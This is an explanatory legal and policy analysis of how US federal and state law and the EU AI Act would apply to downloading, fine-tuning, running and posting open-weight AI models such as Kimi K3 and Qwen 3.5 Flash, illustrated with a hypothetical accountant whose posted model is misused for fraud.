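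Critics doubt that the review is voluntary even for closed models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Kessler gave this view some support in July. When asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate, he said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A company that runs its own model has good reason to comply, but the threat matters much less to a foreign developer that has already published its weights.

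### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. It is the legal basis for most American sanctions. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese AI companies that had stolen American technology through distillation, but by November it had not done so, according to a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times.

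If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay for its API. They might still be allowed to download its weights for free, because Congress has barred the president from using this act to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs, but it mentions neither software nor model weights.

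In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, whose users share videos and messages. Congress later passed the separate law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. That law covers apps on which people have accounts and share content, so it doesn't apply to a file of weights. It fines app stores and hosting companies but does not punish users.

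The accountant could argue that weights are information that Moonshot has published. The government would reply that everything on the statute's list is something people read, watch or listen to, while a model is a tool. The government's argument would be stronger if courts had decided that weights are not speech, though the exception does not have to cover exactly what the First Amendment protects.

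A case about cryptocurrency may help her more. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that North Korean hackers had used to hide stolen money. Part of it was software that ran automatically and that nobody, even its programmers, could alter or withdraw. A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not block this part, because the act covers foreigners' property and nobody owned the software. Nobody can withdraw the accountant's copy of Kimi K3 either. But a developer that attaches licence terms to its weights keeps some claim over how people use them, and the government could argue that this claim is enough of a foreign interest. The ruling also doesn't bind judges in Ohio.

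### Kaspersky and the rules on foreign technology

If the US government wanted to restrict Chinese models, its most promising legal tool would be an executive order that President Trump signed in 2019. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. The department must first find that the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk, for example to critical infrastructure. Its definition of a transaction includes importing, installing and using the technology, and hosting applications for download. On paper, that could cover both Hugging Face, which hosts the models, and the accountant who runs one.

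In June 2024 the department used this power against ordinary software for the first time. Kaspersky, a Russian company, sold antivirus programs that millions of people had on their home computers. The department banned its new sales in the United States from 20 July and its updates to existing customers there from 29 September. American companies could no longer resell its programs or build them into their own products.

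People who already had Kaspersky's software could keep using it without legal penalty, though the department urged them to switch and warned that they would bear the risk themselves. Penalties were unnecessary because antivirus software soon loses most of its usefulness without updates on new viruses. In September, many customers were surprised to find that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed another company's product.

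The Kaspersky ban shows that the government can bar an ordinary program on security grounds before anyone commits a crime with it. Calling local AI "ordinary software" would therefore not necessarily put it out of the government's reach. But some of the Commerce Department's reasons for the ban apply to an offline model better than others.

| The department's concern about Kaspersky | Kimi K3 running offline |
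|---|---|
| The Russian government could direct the company | The Chinese government could direct Moonshot, but not a copy already in Ohio |
| The software could read customers' files and send data to Russia | The model has no connection through which to send data |
| Kaspersky could install malicious code or withhold vital updates | Moonshot can't change the copy, though it could have hidden a flaw before release |
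| Other companies built the software into their products | Companies do this with Chinese models too |

A similar order against Moonshot, if it survived in court, would probably stop American companies from hosting Kimi K3 or building products on it. It would affect people who already had the weights less. Unlike an antivirus program, a model that summarises tax files works just as well after its developer stops supporting it, although better models will come along.

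The government could try to go further and forbid people to run the model, since the definition includes use. It would then have to explain why one person's offline copy posed an unacceptable national risk when millions of copies of Kaspersky's software did not require a ban on use. The 2019 order also rests on the emergency powers act, so the exception for informational materials applies here too. Someone challenging a ban on free model weights would have a better claim to that exception than Kaspersky, which was selling a continuing service with access to its customers' machines.

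### What the government buys

The government has the most freedom when it chooses its own software. Congress banned Kaspersky software from federal systems in 2017, and an appeals court upheld the ban. The Commerce Department banned sales to everyone else seven years later. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and covers contractors' use of them in defence work. Congress has not passed the wider ban on Chinese models in federal work that the House committees recommended. If the accountant took on a defence contract, she might not be allowed to use DeepSeek's models for it, but she could still use them for her private clients.

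Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows the limits of this power. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

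Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations and the order to contractors, finding that they violated the company's constitutional rights and the law on agency decisions. The judge called the government's evidence "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a different statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's models off its own systems. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the appeals court to reconsider.

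An agency may refuse to buy a model for reasons that would not justify banning it. But officials who try to use government contracts to control companies' private business risk losing in court.

### What Congress and the White House might add

Senator Hawley's 2025 bill would fill a gap in existing law by banning imports of Chinese AI technology, starting 180 days after it became law. Its penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine come from the export control act and apply only to wilful violations. The exception for informational materials limits only what the president can do under the emergency powers act, so it would not apply to a ban passed by Congress, although the First Amendment still would.

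The word "wilfully" gives users some protection, because prosecutors would have to prove that the accountant knew she was breaking the law when she downloaded Kimi K3. The bill also bans importing Chinese technology but not possessing it, so she could apparently go on running the weights if she had downloaded them before the ban began. The bill is still a proposal and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, although Hawley could reintroduce it.

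The disclosure plan is at an even earlier stage. Three people told Reuters in November 2026 that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to list on their websites the Chinese models they use. Officials hoped embarrassment would discourage companies from using the models, avoiding a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule, and it isn't clear which statute would authorize it. Airbnb, one of the plan's targets, has already said that it uses some Chinese models. It would be much harder to catch a company that ran a Chinese model on its own servers without saying so, or built one into a product, as Cursor's maker did.

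## How each view would change the rules for one user

How much each view would change the current rules depends on what a person does with a model, so suppose the accountant in Ohio does more with one than most home users do.

She downloads Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which fits on her gaming graphics card, and uses it to draft letters. The letters are stiff, so she fine-tunes the model on public tax guidance and several thousand sample letters. Her card lacks the memory for this, so she rents an Nvidia H100 for an evening. She posts the improved version on Hugging Face for other accountants. A stranger in Nevada downloads it, uses it to write letters that seem to come from the Internal Revenue Service, and swindles retired people in California out of $40,000.

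The ordinary-software view and the case for a legal right would both leave her free to do all this, but a right would require the government to justify any later restriction. Release control would require a reviewer to clear powerful models before anyone published them. Full control of possession and use is only an idea, since even Senator Hawley's bill wouldn't ban keeping a copy. The version below borrows from the federal rules on explosives. People would need a licence to have a listed model and could pass it only to other licence holders.

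A real rule might well exempt a model this small. To see what the rules would do, assume it doesn't.

| | Ordinary software | Legal right | Release control | Full security control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Free | Free | Free for her, but American sites can't offer the model until a reviewer clears it | She needs a licence |
| Run | Free | Free | Free | Her licence covers it |
| Fine-tune | Free | Free | Free | She needs approval for the changed model |
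| Post | Free | Free | She needs clearance, unless the rule exempts small changes | Only to licence holders |
| Burden of proof | She must show that a new restriction is irrational | The government must show that a new restriction is justified | The publisher must show the model is safe, or the agency that it is dangerous | She must show that she qualifies |
| Liability before the fraud | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone who published without clearance | Also anyone who had the model without a licence |
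| Liability for the fraud | The stranger, and possibly her if she was careless | The same | The same | The same |

### Cells that may look odd

The first two columns are nearly identical because a right matters only once somebody tries to restrict her. If Ohio had Montana's act, courts would apply strict scrutiny to any city limit on these steps. Her only defense against Congress would be the First Amendment, which probably protects running the model better than posting the weights.

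Under release control, she could lawfully keep a model that no American company would be allowed to offer her. If Alibaba never applied for clearance, Hugging Face couldn't host Qwen, but she could still download it from a Chinese site. This follows from the decision to leave private users alone, though it looks like a loophole.

Having to get clearance before posting a model would be harder on her than on Alibaba. If Alibaba ignores the American reviewer, she is the first publisher in the chain whom an American court can easily punish. She didn't build the model, and she has no means of testing whether it can help make a pathogen. The reviewer couldn't keep up either. Hugging Face hosts about 150,000 models derived from Qwen, and if one person could check five a day, clearing them all would take 120 people about a year. For the system to work, the reviewer would probably have to run its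 own tests on Alibaba's original model, with the refusals removed, and let people post slightly modified versions of any model that passed.

Full control would be easiest to enforce when she rents the H100, which is the least harmful step, because the rental company knows who she is and could ask for her licence. Nobody sees her run the model at home. If police found an unlicensed copy, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was hers, but they wouldn't have to prove that she had harmed anyone or meant to.

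### Who pays for the fraud

The stranger is guilty of fraud under all four regimes. It is harder to say whether his victims could also recover their money from the accountant, which would matter if the stranger had spent it or vanished.

She didn't help him in the sense criminal law requires, because she didn't know about him. Even a civil claim for aiding him would probably fail. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies whose services Islamic State had used. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the companies hadn't aided the attack merely by offering everyone a service that terrorists also used.

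The victims might have a stronger claim in negligence. They would have to show that she failed to take reasonable care, and that this led to their loss in a way she could have foreseen. A licence that disclaims all liability wouldn't block their claim, because they never accepted it. But courts are reluctant to blame one person for another's deliberate crime, and a model that writes convincing tax letters has mostly honest uses.

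Her position would be worse if the fine-tuning had also weakened the model's refusals. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can do this by accident, and that standard tests often miss it. A court might then ask whether a careful accountant would have tested the model before posting it. Few people who post fine-tuned models have the resources for much testing, so expecting it of them could discourage them almost as much as requiring a licence.

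State laws also differ. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in court that it caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review. The accountant modified one, but the rule hardly affects her because her defence is that a man in Nevada committed the fraud. It would matter more if he had used an AI agent and the agent had chosen the victims. Even then, the rule only removes a defence, so the victims would still have to prove the rest of their case. Liability under Texas's AI law depends on what the developer or distributor intended, and a defendant is protected from that law's penalties when somebody else misuses the system.

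Release control could make the accountant safer from lawsuits if legislators gave some protection to people who obtained clearance. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, offers a similar trade. Developers who published safety documents would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. But the bill defines a developer as someone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing, so it would protect OpenAI and not the accountant.

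### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

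None of them covers Qwen 3.5 Flash, as far as anyone can tell from its size. If Alibaba trained it on as many tokens as its Qwen3 models, at six operations per weight for each token, the total would be:

6 × 35 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10^24

That is about a thirteenth of the threshold, and the actual total is lower for any model that uses only some of its weights at each step.

If she fine-tuned a larger model that did pass 10^26, the result would still be a frontier model, because the laws count the original training as well as later changes. But she would not become a frontier developer in California, because *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, reserves that term for someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies the definition.

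The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* changed the wording to cover a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. On a very literal reading, the computing power someone else used for that run could count as hers. A court would probably reject this reading, since it would make any hobbyist who adjusted a large model a frontier developer.

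An earlier version of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have more directly regulated people who modify models. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Her evening on the H100 uses perhaps 2 × 10^18 operations, about 14 million times fewer.

Private users have no duties under any of the three laws. The disclosure section of New York's law requires a statement only from large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The section also lets the state fine "any person" who "operates a large frontier model" there without filing a statement, and someone who runs a model at home is arguably operating it. But the fine is for failing to file a statement the section requires, so it doesn't apply to private users.

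A developer that publishes a model's weights has deployed the model, because the laws define deployment as making it available for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller ones have to publish little more than a contact method, the release date, the languages and outputs the model supports, and its intended uses. A startup could therefore release the weights of a frontier model without publishing any assessment of what the model might help people do, though it would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might need another law later.

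The definition of catastrophic risk also favors one side of the dispute over marginal risk, the people who worry that each release makes the next one look acceptable. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook gives the same help, but not by showing that an older open model does.

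Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits, starting in 2028. The fraud victims couldn't sue under the New York or Illinois laws, because both expressly bar private suits. According to Wilson Sonsini, California's law has no such bar but leaves civil penalties to the attorney general.

| Law | Developers | People who modify a model | Private users |
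|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations: transparency report, and serious incidents within 15 days. Large developers also need a safety framework | Only if they use more than 10^26 operations themselves | No duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must file a disclosure statement | As in California | No duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to New York, plus yearly audits of large developers | Probably as in California | No duties |
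| EU AI Act | Above about 10^23: documentation, copyright policy and training summary. Above 10^25: also risk assessment, incident reports and security | Generally only above a third of the original's training compute | No duties for personal use |

### The European rules

The EU AI Act applies to far more models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either produce language or turn text into images or video. Alibaba's model almost certainly qualifies. On the estimate above, its training would have taken slightly fewer than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

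Alibaba might qualify for the partial open-source exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an exempt provider needn't prepare technical documents for regulators and downstream companies, or appoint a representative in Europe. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely, so Mistral Large 4, which has tighter terms, may not qualify. A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. Like release control, this rule singles out the most capable open models, but the Act doesn't require Alibaba to obtain a licence before publishing one.

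The Act separately exempts individuals engaged in "a purely personal non-professional activity" from its duties on users, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exemption depends on why she uses the model, not on who owns the hardware. If she lived in Lyon, it would cover her when she planned a holiday with Qwen but not when she drafted a client's letter on the same card. The distinction would matter little in practice, because most duties on professional users concern high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants.

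The personal exemption would not protect her when she posted the model. The definition of a provider, also in Mishcon de Reya's copy, includes individuals and covers models they give away. It can apply to someone in Ohio too if Europeans can download the result. (The Act does limit supply on the market to commercial activity. That may spare a hobbyist, but it would be less help to an accountant who posted a model to attract clients.)

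What protects her better is how little she changed. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's one-third limit is a rough test for this. Alibaba may never have published the original's training compute, in which case she can use a third of 10^23, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. If she trained on 10 million tokens, she would need about:

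6 × 35 billion × 10 million = 2.1 × 10^18

This is about 1/16,000 of the limit. She would have to run a single H100 for roughly three and a half years to reach it. Even then, she would only have to document her own changes.

Removing the refusals from a far more dangerous model would also fall below the limit, but it could still significantly change the systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that someone who did this was a provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

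Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the separate exemption for open-source AI systems "surprisingly limited". If she built her model into a free program for screening job applicants, the program would count as high-risk and lose that exemption, although the model might keep its own exemption.

### What the labels hide

People who see local AI as speech and people who see it as a security problem would both send the stranger to prison for fraud. Neither side has to compromise on this, because a First Amendment right to use a model has never included a right to commit fraud with it. They disagree about what the accountant should have to do before anyone knows the stranger exists.

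The size of the possible harm matters more here than whether weights are speech. If reviewing a model cost $1 million, including what the public loses through delay, it would be absurd to require a review to prevent a $40,000 fraud, which a court can partly put right. If the danger were an epidemic costing $1 trillion, reviews would pay for themselves by preventing one epidemic per million releases. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability.

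A defender of free speech can object that the calculation leaves out how officials might abuse the power to withhold permission, such as by delaying a model that embarrasses the president. Published tests, deadlines and appeals would reduce that danger, but they wouldn't satisfy people who reject any requirement for advance permission.

People who hold the "security" view also want very different things. Some want models tested before publication, while others want to license home computers. On downloading, running and fine-tuning, the first group has more in common with the accountant than with the second group.

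### Rules that could survive either way

Criminal liability is the easiest to agree on. A legislature could punish people who use a model for fraud, or who distribute one intending to help criminals, without deciding whether weights are speech. Punishing careless publication would be riskier. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government must show at least recklessness before it convicts someone for making threats. If courts treated weights as speech, they might set a similar requirement for punishing people who publish them. People focused on security object that prosecution comes too late for the worst harms, and often fails when the criminal is anonymous or abroad.

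Procurement rules fit both views because a government can choose its own software. If Ohio hired the accountant to audit a state agency, it could tell her to keep Alibaba's model away from the agency's files. The rule wouldn't affect the stranger in Nevada. People on the other side worry that such a rule would also change private work, since a small firm that can't afford two systems may drop the model entirely. The Constitution limits the conditions a government can attach to its money. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't make American groups adopt a policy against prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded programme. A contract that barred the accountant from recommending Chinese models to her private clients would probably fail for a similar reason.

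California, New York and Illinois already rely mainly on disclosure, which doesn't require anyone to approve a release. But requiring a company to disclose information can also raise a First Amendment problem. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. In 1985 the Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs, because this was factual and uncontroversial. A model's release date or country of origin should pass the same test. A company's opinion of its own catastrophic risks is less clearly factual. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, partly because the reports required opinions on a disputed subject. A developer could challenge SB 53's risk summaries on the same ground, though California would answer that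 tests of hacking skill are much more factual.

People worried about security object that a company can disclose a danger accurately and release the model anyway, or describe the danger inaccurately. California has tried to address inaccurate disclosure. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state is setting up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two federal AI safety bills. Good auditors could tell the public whether a large developer had followed its own framework, but not what the stranger was doing with the accountant's copy. The accountant couldn't say either, because a model running offline in Nevada sends no incident reports to the person who posted it.
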